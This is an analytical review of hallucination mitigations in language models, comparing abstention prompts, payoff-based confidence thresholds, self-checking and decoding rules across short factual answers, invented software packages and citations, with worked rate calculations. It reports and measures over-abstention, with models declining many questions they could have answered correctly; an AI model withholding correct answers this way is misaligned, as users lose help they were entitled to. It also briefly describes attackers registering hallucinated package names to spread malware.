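# How far hallucination mitigations carry over between facts, technical claims, code and citations in language models

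## Kinds of invented content and how transfer is measured

Large language models sometimes write things that read as fact but have no support in their sources or in the world. Researchers call this hallucination. Examples include a wrong date, a guarantee about a processor that no manual gives, a call to a nonexistent function, and a reference to a nonexistent paper. One of the simplest mitigations is a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request. Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an early guide for users of the Claude models, recommends telling the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, especially on fact-based questions, and gives a question about the capital of Burkina Faso as an example. Anthropic's current guide, *Reduce hallucinations*, repeats the advice and adds that it "can drastically reduce false information".

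Neither guide gives figures on whether the line, if it works on trivia, also stops the same model from inventing a function argument or a paper, and little research has addressed the question. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) point out that work on abstention, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, has studied factual question answering rather than code. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried four methods that other researchers had designed for factual prose. As far as they knew, nobody had tested these methods on invented software packages before.

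A mitigation transfers when it reduces hallucination on one kind of output and also on another. Most studies measure only one kind, so their results can be compared with those of other studies but do not test transfer.

### Output types and subject matter

An output type is the form of what the model produces. A short factual answer is a name, date or number in reply to a question with one right answer, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *HalluLens*). A technical explanation is prose about how something works. When Dasu and colleagues gave 17 models programming requests that nobody could satisfy, one model defended an impossible design with an invented quotation from the Intel processor manual.

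Code includes install commands, imports and function calls as well as the program's own logic. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, in which the Python function is real but the second argument is not. A package hallucination is code or advice that names a software package absent from both the relevant registry (the public index from which programmers download packages) and the language's standard library. Much bad code contains no hallucination. To tell the two apart, Dasu and colleagues ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing what it refers to. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an ordinary error because the debugger could fix it this way, while an import of a module that does not exist is a hallucination because the debugger would have to replace the import.

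A citation can go wrong in two ways. In a reference failure, the source does not exist or its details are wrong. In a content-grounding failure, the source exists but does not support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited a real paper on SimpleQA with every bibliographic detail correct, but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time.

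A single response often mixes these types. Of the hallucinated responses that Dasu and colleagues collected, 43 percent contained runnable code, with the falsehood in a comment, a name or the surrounding prose. A check against a package registry would miss all of these responses.

Output type is separate from subject matter. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 short questions in six domains, including software engineering. One question is what type of error JavaScript throws when a programmer applies `delete` to `super.prop`. The subject is software, but the output is a factual answer of a few words. A model that sensibly declines such questions might still invent packages when it writes a program. The legal questions of Fan and colleagues share a subject with the law questions in *AA-Omniscience*, but they require long answers with citations.

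*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) documents systematic inconsistencies between the short and long answers that models give about the same facts. A model that gets a fact right in one format may therefore get it wrong in the other.

### Where mitigations act

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) sorts mitigations into prompt-based, retrieval-based, reasoning-based and training-based methods. A finer division, by the point at which they act, is useful for studying transfer.

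- An instruction asks for care, for instance by telling the model to answer only when it is very confident.
- An escape hatch names an acceptable alternative to answering, as in the AA-Omniscience prompt that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, where admitting ignorance counts as better than a wrong answer.
- A decoding rule changes how the software picks each next piece of text, for example by always taking the most probable one.
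- Self-checking sends a draft back to the model for review and revision, as in the second "review" prompt of *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of invented packages for the Rust language.
- Retrieval looks up relevant documents or registry entries and adds them to the prompt.
- Training changes the model itself, for instance with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, a scheme that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, examine.

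Transfer means slightly different things for different mitigations. A developer can move an instruction permitting the model to say "I don't know" from trivia to code word for word. Retrieval needs a new database, since a package registry doesn't contain court cases, but the procedure might transfer. Mitigations also differ in what they can fix. As Bang and colleagues observe, refusing when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding factual knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing fact.

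### Rates and coverage

The hallucination rate, h, is the number of invented items divided by the number of items the model produces. An item may be an answer, a claim, a package, a reference or a whole response. Coverage is the share of requests the model still answers, or the number of items it still supplies, with the mitigation in place. The relative reduction is 1 − (h after / h before). In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, self-checking lowered a DeepSeek model's rate by 3.26 percentage points, from 21.92 to 18.66 percent, a relative reduction of about 15 percent. Retrieval raised a Qwen2.5 model's rate by 0.34 points, so the relative reduction was negative.

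The error rate among answered questions can hide large differences in how often models refuse to answer. Bang and colleagues tested models on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83 percent of the questions and was wrong in 48 percent of the answers it gave, while GPT-4o refused only 4 percent and was wrong in 45 percent of its answers.

Many of those refusals may be over-abstention, meaning the model declined when it would have been right. Researchers rarely know what a model would have said, so they use a proxy. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. This proxy tends to overcount, because some answerable questions have answers the model does not know.

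The rate of invented content can also fall only because the model produces fewer items. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that the first two citations in a list are markedly more reliable than those from the third onward. Suppose a user makes ten requests for five references each, and the model invents one in ten references in the first two positions and one in two after that. A mitigation that only ends every list after the second reference would cut the rate from 34% (17 of 50) to 10% (2 of 20).

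| Made-up example | Full lists | Lists cut to two |
|---|---|---|
| References produced | 50 | 20 |
| Invented references | 17 | 2 |
| Genuine references | 33 | 18 |
| Hallucination rate h | 34% | 10% |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% |

The relative reduction is 71 percent, although the model has not improved on a single reference and the user has lost 15 genuine ones.

Some other measures improve even when a model withholds answers at random. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and half its answers are then withheld at random. About 20 wrong answers remain, so the error rate per question asked falls from 40 to about 20 percent, although the rate per answer given is still about 40 percent. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical models. The first answers 5 percent of questions and is right on 99 percent of those, while the second answers 80 percent and is right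 on 90 percent. The first model's hallucination rate per question asked is 0.05 percent, compared with 8 percent for the second. Yet the second might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5 percent of answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched coverage, meaning that each method answers the same share of questions.

Measures for longer outputs also need to account for models that avoid errors by saying less. Fan and colleagues draw five claims at random from each response, so that a model gains less by making few claims. The judge sees the same number of claims from each response, but a model that makes only safe claims will still score better. For package lists, Djire and colleagues add a utility score that rewards valid packages relevant to the task and gives an empty list zero. This score is useful because at least one of their defences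 cut valid packages along with invented ones.

### Why rates from different studies do not line up

Studies that report a "hallucination rate" often divide by different things.

| Study | Output | What the authors divide |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Short answers | Wrong answers, by all questions not answered correctly, abstentions included |
| Bang and colleagues | Short answers | Wrong answers, by questions answered |
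| Fan and colleagues | Prose with citations | Claims that fail on reference or content, by verifiable claims |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Responses with at least one invention, by all responses |
| Djire and colleagues | Package lists | Packages that do not exist, by packages produced |

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion even within one output type. By the measure of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a hallucination rate of 81 percent and an accuracy of 39 percent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku has a hallucination rate of 26 percent and an accuracy of 16 percent. From these figures, leaving partially correct answers aside, about 56 percent of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with about 58 percent of Haiku's. Haiku has the lower hallucination rate because it answered less often. That is useful when errors do serious harm, but someone who reads only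 the hallucination rates would expect Haiku's answers to be much more trustworthy.

Hallucination rates are harder to compare across output types. Fan and colleagues report rates for GPT-5.2-thinking of 75.3 percent on research questions and 32.2 percent on coding, but the first is per claim and the second is per response, so the figures don't show that the model invents less in code. If a program makes ten function calls and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being invented, the chance that the response contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. A per-response rate in the thirties is therefore compatible with a very low rate per call, or with a high one if the programs are short. Fan and colleagues had a good reason to score each program as a whole, since a search for an isolated function call finds nothing when the program itself defines the function. However,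 their published average over all four domains mixes per-claim and per-response rates.

The measured rate also depends on the method of averaging. For the same Qwen-1.5b outputs on Rust prompts, Djire and colleagues report a rate of invented packages of 63.1 percent when they pool all the packages, and 39.8 percent when they compute a rate for each prompt and then average. The rates differ because long lists contained more invented packages, and because a prompt that yielded no packages counted as zero in the second calculation.

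Measured changes within one output type are more reliable. If the same researchers count the same items in the same way before and after a mitigation, the unit cancels out of the relative reduction, leaving only coverage to check. Comparing relative reductions between output types is less reliable, though the direction of the change is safer to compare than its size. In the ten-call program, suppose a mitigation halves the chance of invention per call from 20 to 10 percent. The per-response rate falls only from 89 to 65 percent, a relative reduction of 27 percent instead of 50. A per-response study can therefore make a mitigation look weaker on code than it is.

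### What a clean transfer test holds fixed

A clean test of transfer applies one mitigation to at least two output types, measures each type with and without it, and keeps the model, instruction, subject matter and difficulty the same.

Tests of transfer should keep the model fixed because a mitigation's effect depends on the model. The self-checking method of Djire and colleagues gave Llama-8B its lowest hallucination rate in all four programming languages, but often ranked among the weaker methods on other models. Prompt wording also affects the rate. When Dasu and colleagues phrased impossible requests as internal documentation work, models hallucinated on 64 percent of them, against 43 percent when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so some of that 21-point gap (95 percent interval 8 to 34) may come from the requests themselves, but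 the gap is large enough to hide the effect of a modest mitigation.

To grade difficulty, Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the link network, a rough guide to how often its content appears in training data. Models generally refused more often on obscure pages and made fewer errors on prominent ones. If a study tests famous trivia and obscure software packages, a mitigation may seem not to transfer when the real difference is how well the training data covered each.

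To help control for subject and difficulty, a researcher could build every item from the same fact. For example, Python's `json.loads` has no argument for ignoring comments. The researcher could ask which argument does this, ask how the function treats comments, request a program that reads a JSON file containing comments, and request a citation to the feature's documentation, each with and without the escape hatch. The four tasks would still not be equally hard, so the researcher should also report the hallucination rates without the mitigation and ideally match them across tasks.

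The test also needs items the model should answer, because otherwise a model that declines everything would look perfect. Dasu and colleagues wrote 91 solvable versions of their impossible requests by changing as little as they could, for example by swapping a fictional package for a real one that does the same job. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the models that abstained most on nonexistent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

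Djire and colleagues come fairly close to this design within software. They gave the same models the same instructions twice, asking first for a list of packages and then for a complete program. Self-checking improved the lists but did not reliably improve the programs.

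## Permission to abstain in factual question answering

Anthropic advises letting a model say "I don't know", which is the simplest form of permission to abstain. A model that would otherwise have answered every question can then choose to decline. This replaces some wrong answers with abstentions, but also some right ones.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted both on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Their plain prompt only asked for an answer. A second prompt added "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know'" and told the model to follow any such reply with its best guess. If the guess was right, the model had abstained on a question it could have answered, so the researchers could estimate over-abstention directly.

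Under the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of the questions, and 53 percent of its answers were wrong. With permission to decline, it answered 29 percent, and 22 percent of those answers were wrong, a relative reduction of 59 percent in the error rate. Judging by its best guesses, GPT-5 mini could answer about 48 of every 100 questions correctly, but it withheld about 26 of those answers. It also withheld about 45 of the 52 it would have got wrong. The abstentions were far from random, but more than a third of them withheld a correct answer.

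The effect of giving permission to abstain varied widely between models. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70 percent of the questions, and its error rate fell from 44 to about 33 percent while it kept 84 percent of its correct answers. Llama-3-8B declined 99.8 percent of the questions, so a developer who tested only Llama would conclude that adding this permission to the prompt makes the model useless.

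These figures are a limited guide to ordinary use because the prompt also asks for a best guess. The model loses very little by declining, so it may decline more readily than it would if "I don't know" ended the reply. The GPT-5 mini results may also have come from a different model, since Zong and colleagues list its identifier in their appendix as "openai/gpt-5.5".

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain guessing in two steps, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday can only produce a plausible date. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities match its training text, the share of such facts it gets wrong will be at least roughly the share that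 appears exactly once in that text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The result holds even when the training text contains no errors.

This bound applies to the model at the end of pretraining. The model could still learn to decline to answer during later training, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

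The second step explains why further training has not solved the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, even if it picks a birthday at random from 365 days. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could score below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

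Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards guessing. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower.

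The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring is the main reason today's models guess, because that is a claim about how companies develop them. In an experiment that bears on part of this claim, the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones. A company that ranked models by accuracy would therefore have a reason to reject the mitigation, though the experiment does not establish that this is why models guess.

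### The threshold instruction

Permission to say "I don't know" doesn't specify how unsure the model must be before it declines. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that states a confidence threshold t and the scoring rule. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points.

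The penalty makes t the break-even point. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats declining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 percent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 paper has 3.)

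A prompt can set the same threshold by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns t, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues call the two versions strategically equivalent and used the reward in their 2026 experiments because it is simpler to understand. With t = 0.75, the prompt offers the model 75 percent credit for abstaining.

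The rule helps only if the model has a reasonable estimate of p and acts on it. There is some evidence that telling a model how it will be scored changes its behaviour. When Kalai and colleagues included the scoring in the SimpleQA prompts, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, the reverse of their usual order.

### Do models follow the stated payoffs?

The full I-CALM prompt of Zong and colleagues adds three elements to the escape hatch. It asks for a confidence figure between 0 and 1. It lists payoffs, usually +1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also opens with five general principles, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". The model receives no actual points, so any effect comes from the wording.

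By the same reasoning as before, if an error loses b points and abstaining earns g, answering has the higher expected score when p − b(1 − p) > g, or p > (b + g)/(1 + b). With b = 1 and g = 0.4, the threshold is 0.7. The instruction that Kalai and colleagues propose includes its threshold, but the I-CALM prompt does not, so the model has to calculate it.

Zong and colleagues varied GPT-5 mini's reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8, which raises the chance of being right needed to justify an answer from 60 to 90 percent. When the prompt asked for the model's confidence and stated the payoffs but left out the principles, the share of questions it answered fell only from 69 to 65 percent. At the highest reward, 40 percent of its answers were still wrong. That figure would have been 10 percent or less if the model had answered only when it had at least a 90 percent chance of being right.

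More extreme payoffs had equally odd effects. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 left the error rate among answers at about 42 percent. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, always abstaining would have scored highest, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68 percent of its correct answers.

The model also responded differently to penalties and rewards, although the two are equivalent on paper. With a one-point penalty for errors and no reward for abstaining, the threshold is 0.5, and the model answered 85 percent of the questions. With no penalty and a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, the threshold is only 0.2, so the model should have answered more, but it answered 77 percent. Mentioning a reward for "I don't know" seems to have mattered much more than the size of the reward, at least within the ordinary range.

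Poor confidence estimates are part of the difficulty. Under the full prompt, the average gap between the models' stated confidence in the answers they gave and their actual accuracy was 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 31 for Gemini and 50 for Llama. A confidence threshold cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model is about equally confident in both.

### Comparing the wordings

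Zong and colleagues tested several prompt wordings on GPT-5 mini with the same questions, so the wordings can be compared. The table gives their results as answers per 100 PopQA questions. Every prompt except the plain one permits "I don't know". The last two columns score the answers as Kalai and colleagues suggest, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, and −1 or −3 for an error.

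| Prompt | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score, error costs 1 | Score, error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 45.1 | 51.4 | −6 | −109 |
| Permission, confidence, one-point penalty | 85% | 43.6 | 41.2 | 2 | −80 |
| The same, plus 0.4 for abstaining | 69% | 40.1 | 28.8 | 11 | −46 |
| The same, plus five principles (I-CALM) | 56% | 36.4 | 20.0 | 16 | −24 |
| Permission only | 29% | 22.6 | 6.4 | 16 | 3 |

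The more elaborate prompts removed many more wrong answers than right ones. Compared with the plain question, I-CALM lost about 9 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 31 wrong ones. Compared with I-CALM, permission alone lost another 14 right answers and avoided another 14 wrong ones. Zong and colleagues describe the abstention under permission alone as excessive, but whether it is depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If an error loses as many points as a right answer earns, I-CALM and permission alone score about the same. If it loses three times as many, permission alone is the only prompt in the table that scores better than refusing every question.

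Removing only the request for a confidence figure from the I-CALM prompt reduced coverage from 56 to 25 percent, close to the level for permission alone. This may be because the model declines less often when it can express doubt with a low number instead.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a bare "do not make things up" on factual questions. The closest evidence is a version of I-CALM that kept the permission to abstain, the payoffs and the confidence request, but only one of the five principles, "Do not make assumptions without evidence". Adding this sentence lowered the error rate among answers from 42 to 37 percent, compared with 36 percent for all five principles. The total scores that Zong and colleagues report imply that coverage fell from 69 to about 56 percent, roughly the same as with all five. A short warning against unsupported claims can therefore further reduce errors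 among answers when the prompt already permits abstention. It may do less without that permission.

An example from Kalai and colleagues is consistent with this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday with the words "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". The prompt implied that the model could decline but offered no phrase for doing so, and in three attempts the model gave three different wrong dates. It might have guessed even with such a phrase, and one question is too few to test the effect of wording.

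### How far the result holds among factual questions

Besides the error rate, Zong and colleagues report how well a model limits its abstentions to questions it would get wrong. They take the share of would-be errors the model withholds and subtract the share of would-be right answers it withholds. A model that abstains at random scores about 0, and one that withholds every error and nothing else scores 1. GPT-5 mini scored 0.35 with only permission to abstain and 0.44 with the full I-CALM prompt.

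The researchers also compared I-CALM with a simpler use of confidence. They asked each model for a confidence figure without announcing any payoffs, then kept the most confident answers until coverage matched I-CALM's. Their headline result is that I-CALM improves the targeting of abstentions by an average of 28.7 percent over this method, but targeting fell by 8 percent for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Llama.

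Better targeting on this measure does not always give users better answers, either. On Gemini, I-CALM scored 0.38 and permission alone scored 0.31. But with either prompt, the model answered about 70 percent of the questions and got 32 to 33 percent of those answers wrong, so users would have seen 48 right and 23 wrong answers per 100 questions. Most of the difference in targeting comes from the model's best guesses after abstaining, which were worse under I-CALM and so made its abstentions appear better chosen.

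The effect varied in size but was mostly consistent in direction. Zong and colleagues tested five models on three sets of factual questions. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, targeting improved when they added a reward for abstaining and again when they added the principles. Compared with the version that only penalised errors, the full prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered by 11 percentage points for common facts and 12 for rare ones.

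On SimpleQA-Verified, a more difficult set, GPT-5 mini answered 87 percent of the questions wrong with the plain prompt. With permission to decline, it answered only 16 percent of the questions, and 82 percent of those answers were wrong, so it gave about 3 right answers per 100 questions instead of 13. I-CALM kept the share of questions answered at 74 percent and left the error rate at 87 percent. These results differ from those on the easier questions although the form of the output was the same and only the difficulty changed, so a transfer test has to hold difficulty fixed.

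### When the prompt contains the evidence

PopQA and SimpleQA test a model's factual recall. In many applications, the prompt contains a document, and the model has to judge whether it answers the question. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested abstention mainly in this setting, using three older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

The main test had 50 items, ten of each of five kinds. The first kind came with a text containing the answer, the second with no text or one that lacked the answer, the third with two sources that contradicted each other, and the fourth with a text on the right topic that left out the needed fact. The fifth had no available answer but pressed the model to give a confident one. Hintsanen ran every item under four conditions: an ordinary prompt, an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, a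 software check that could block answers, and the instruction and check together.

The software check, which Hintsanen calls a structural gate, does not rely on the model to admit ignorance. It measures how far three sampled answers agree (A), how much the answer's wording survives a rephrased question (P), and what share of the answer's main words appear in the supplied text (C). Each runs from 0 to 1. The gate then computes a "support deficit",

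S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

| Hallucination rate, 50 items | Ordinary prompt | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction accounted for most of the effect. It also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each abstain on one of the ten answerable items, which Hintsanen reports as a 10 percent over-abstention rate. With so few items, the true rate could be much lower or several times higher. The gate blocked none of the answerable items, but it let through 70 percent of the two models' answers when the evidence conflicted. In those cases, the models picked one source and repeated its claim consistently. An answer with A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these cases, has a deficit of 0.54,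 just under the limit.

Hintsanen concludes that neither method is sufficient alone, but the results give limited support for this. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for two of the three models and removed one hallucination in 50 items for GPT-3.5-turbo. The combined method needs about 22 model calls per question.

The gate looks better in a second test, in which Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, without any supporting text. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. With the gate, alone or combined with the instruction, every model abstained on at least 98. However, the test counts every answer as a hallucination, including correct ones. With no text supplied, C is always zero, which pushes every answer towards the gate's limit. The ordinary prompt's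 100 percent hallucination score is also partly a result of the test's design, because a reply counted as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", which the ordinary prompt never mentioned. The test is useful evidence that weaker models may ignore an instruction to abstain, but it does not measure how many false statements the instruction prevents.

Over-abstention differed greatly between the two studies. GPT-4o withheld one answer in ten when the answer was in the prompt, while GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the PopQA answers it could have given from memory. The studies used different models and instructions, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, checking whether a text contains an answer is easier than judging whether a memory is reliable, and writing a function call or a reference without looking it up depends on memory.

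A third kind of question has no right answer, for example because it leaves out necessary information. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), covers such questions. Its subtitle, *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*, indicates that models trained to reason at length do not handle them reliably. Zong and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that a system prompt can, without retraining, materially change how often a model abstains. A prompt that helps a model detect a flawed question may still do little when the question is sound but the model has forgotten the answer.

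## Invented packages and functions in code

Most programming requests, such as a request for code to store passwords, ask for something possible. To answer them, the model has to remember the exact names of the relevant packages and functions, because code with an almost correct name won't work.

### Forms of invention

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who asks for Python code that makes a password safe to store. The model replies with a program that imports a nonexistent package, `securehashlib`, and calls its supposed function `secure_hash` with the argument `rounds=10000`. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) points out that these details make the package look genuine. An attacker who notices that a model keeps suggesting a nonexistent package can register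 the name and put malware there for the next developer to install.

Models also invent parts of things that exist, such as the comment-ignoring argument to `json.loads`. Li and Gao found that GPT-4o-mini specified version 23 of a GitHub Actions plugin whose real version was 3. GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests software automatically. Invented plugins were an even bigger problem. About 70 percent of the plugins GPT-4o-mini recommended did not exist, and the figure for the worst of the four models was 96 percent.

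Some invented package names mix up two real names. Python programs import `google.protobuf`, but developers install the package as `protobuf`. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives `google-protobuf` as an example of a name a model may suggest instead.

Package names are easy to check because each registry has a complete list. Checking a function or argument requires the documentation for the right version of the right package. The mitigation experiments below all count invented packages, so they are only weak evidence about invented functions and arguments.

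Much of this work builds on a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who collected more than a million package recommendations from 16 models. Liu and colleagues report that 19.7 percent of the recommended packages did not exist. Those models are now old, and Djire and colleagues have since found that earlier evaluations wrongly counted parts of Python's standard library, such as `os` and `math`, as inventions because they checked only the package registry. In their own data, this mistake would have raised the Python rate without any mitigation from 24.7 to 32.3 percent. It would also have lowered the measured relative reduction from self-checking from 23 to 12 percent.

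### Telling the model not to invent packages

Li and Gao tested two instructions on GPT-4o-mini, using 20,721 programming questions that asked for example code. The first was not to recommend packages or web addresses that cannot be successfully requested, and the second was to avoid recommending any at all. They also tested their own method, Chain-of-Confirmation, in which the model checks each package before it writes the final program.

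| Condition | Packages | Invented | Valid | Hallucination rate | Relative reduction | Valid packages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1,925 | 146 | 1,779 | 7.6% | | |
| Do not recommend unavailable packages | 1,398 | 90 | 1,308 | 6.4% | 15% | 471 (26%) |
| Avoid packages | 809 | 46 | 763 | 5.7% | 25% | 1,016 (57%) |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 1,512 | 3.6% | 52% | 267 (15%) |

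The rates in the table are calculated from the counts. Li and Gao report 7.48 percent for the first row, but 146 out of 1,925 is 7.58 percent.

The instruction not to recommend unavailable packages, which is close to a bare "do not make things up", lowered the rate of invented packages by only 1.1 percentage points. If each package counts as an independent observation, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.6, so the instruction may not have made the model's package names any more reliable. It more clearly reduced the number of packages the model named, including real ones.

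For factual questions, Zong and colleagues measured targeting as the share of errors removed minus the share of right answers removed. Applying the same measure to code allows a rough comparison. The instruction not to recommend unavailable packages removed 38 percent of the invented packages and 26 percent of the valid ones, which gives a score of 0.12. The instruction to avoid packages scored 0.11, and Chain-of-Confirmation scored 0.46. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini scored 0.35 when allowed to say "I don't know". The models and questions differ, and so do the methods. Li and Gao compared totals from separate runs, whereas Zong and colleagues looked at what the model would have answered to the same question. Still, the two simple instructions in code look much less selective than permission to abstain did on trivia.

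This comparison between studies does not test whether permission to abstain transfers to code. Neither of Li and Gao's instructions gave the model an explicit way to abstain, such as leaving a marked gap when it did not know a suitable package. The model could abstain only by writing the program without the package.

That also makes the losses harder to judge than they are on trivia. Withholding a right answer clearly hurts the user, but a program written without a package may work well, or it may contain a hundred lines of faulty code that the package would have replaced. Li and Gao do not report whether the programs ran. For a developer who cares only about malware, the instruction to avoid packages is arguably the best of the four conditions, since it left the fewest invented names.

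The wording of the request had a much larger effect than either instruction. When Li and Gao asked GPT-4o-mini ordinary programming questions, 8 percent of the Python packages in its answers were invented. When they asked the same questions but requested a package and a code example, the figure was 37 percent. A user who requests a package assumes that a suitable one exists, and the model cannot easily answer without naming one.

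### Chain-of-Confirmation

Chain-of-Confirmation starts from a program that the model has already written, and adds three prompts.

1. The model lists every package that the program installs, along with the registry each should come from.
2. For each package, the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it exists in that registry. The prompt warns it not to accept a name because a similar one exists.
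3. The model writes the program again, using only the packages it has confirmed and adding no others.

For the password program, the second prompt would ask whether `securehashlib` exists in Python's registry. If the model answers no, it has to write the program without that package. A draft that names three packages takes six calls to the model: one for the draft, one for the list, three for the questions and one for the final version.

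Li and Gao reason that a model tends to be more accurate when it answers a separate question about a fact than when it uses the fact in a longer task. Their method turns part of a coding task into a set of factual questions, each with "no" as an acceptable answer. The method's success suggests that GPT-4o-mini often had some knowledge of which packages exist but did not use it while writing code. This success is weaker evidence that a mitigation for factual questions works on code directly, because the model is not writing code when it checks the packages.

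The 57 remaining invented packages could have come from wrong answers in the second step or from new names the model added in the third. The 267 missing valid packages could be ones the model rejected or ones the new program did not need. Li and Gao report only the final totals, which are not enough to separate these causes. They also did not test rewriting the program without asking the questions, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from having a second attempt.

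Other forms of self-checking have had mixed results. Djire and colleagues tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its whole answer up to five times. Across eight small open models, the average rate of invented packages fell from 29.7 to 25.6 percent, a 14 percent relative reduction. Liu and colleagues tested a similar method on five open models and found relative reductions of 10 to 40 percent. CodeLlama had one of the larger reductions, 37 percent, but its number of packages also fell, from 1,004 to 502. Asking about one name at a time may make Chain-of-Confirmation more selective, but none of these studies compared the methods on the same model.

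### Decoding rules designed for factual prose

Djire and colleagues tested transfer more directly by applying four methods for factual prose to packages. They asked each of eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for packages that would help with 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

All four are decoding rules, which use the model's probabilities to choose the next token, or short piece of text. Ordinary sampling picks a token at random according to those probabilities, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable one.

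Contrastive decoding compares two models, a larger "expert" and a smaller "amateur". The software prefers tokens that the expert finds much more probable than the amateur does, on the theory that the difference reflects the expert's better knowledge. DoLa makes a similar comparison within a single model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the software can read a prediction from an early layer as well as from the last one. In its basic form, DoLa scores a token x by

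log p_last(x) − log p_early(x).

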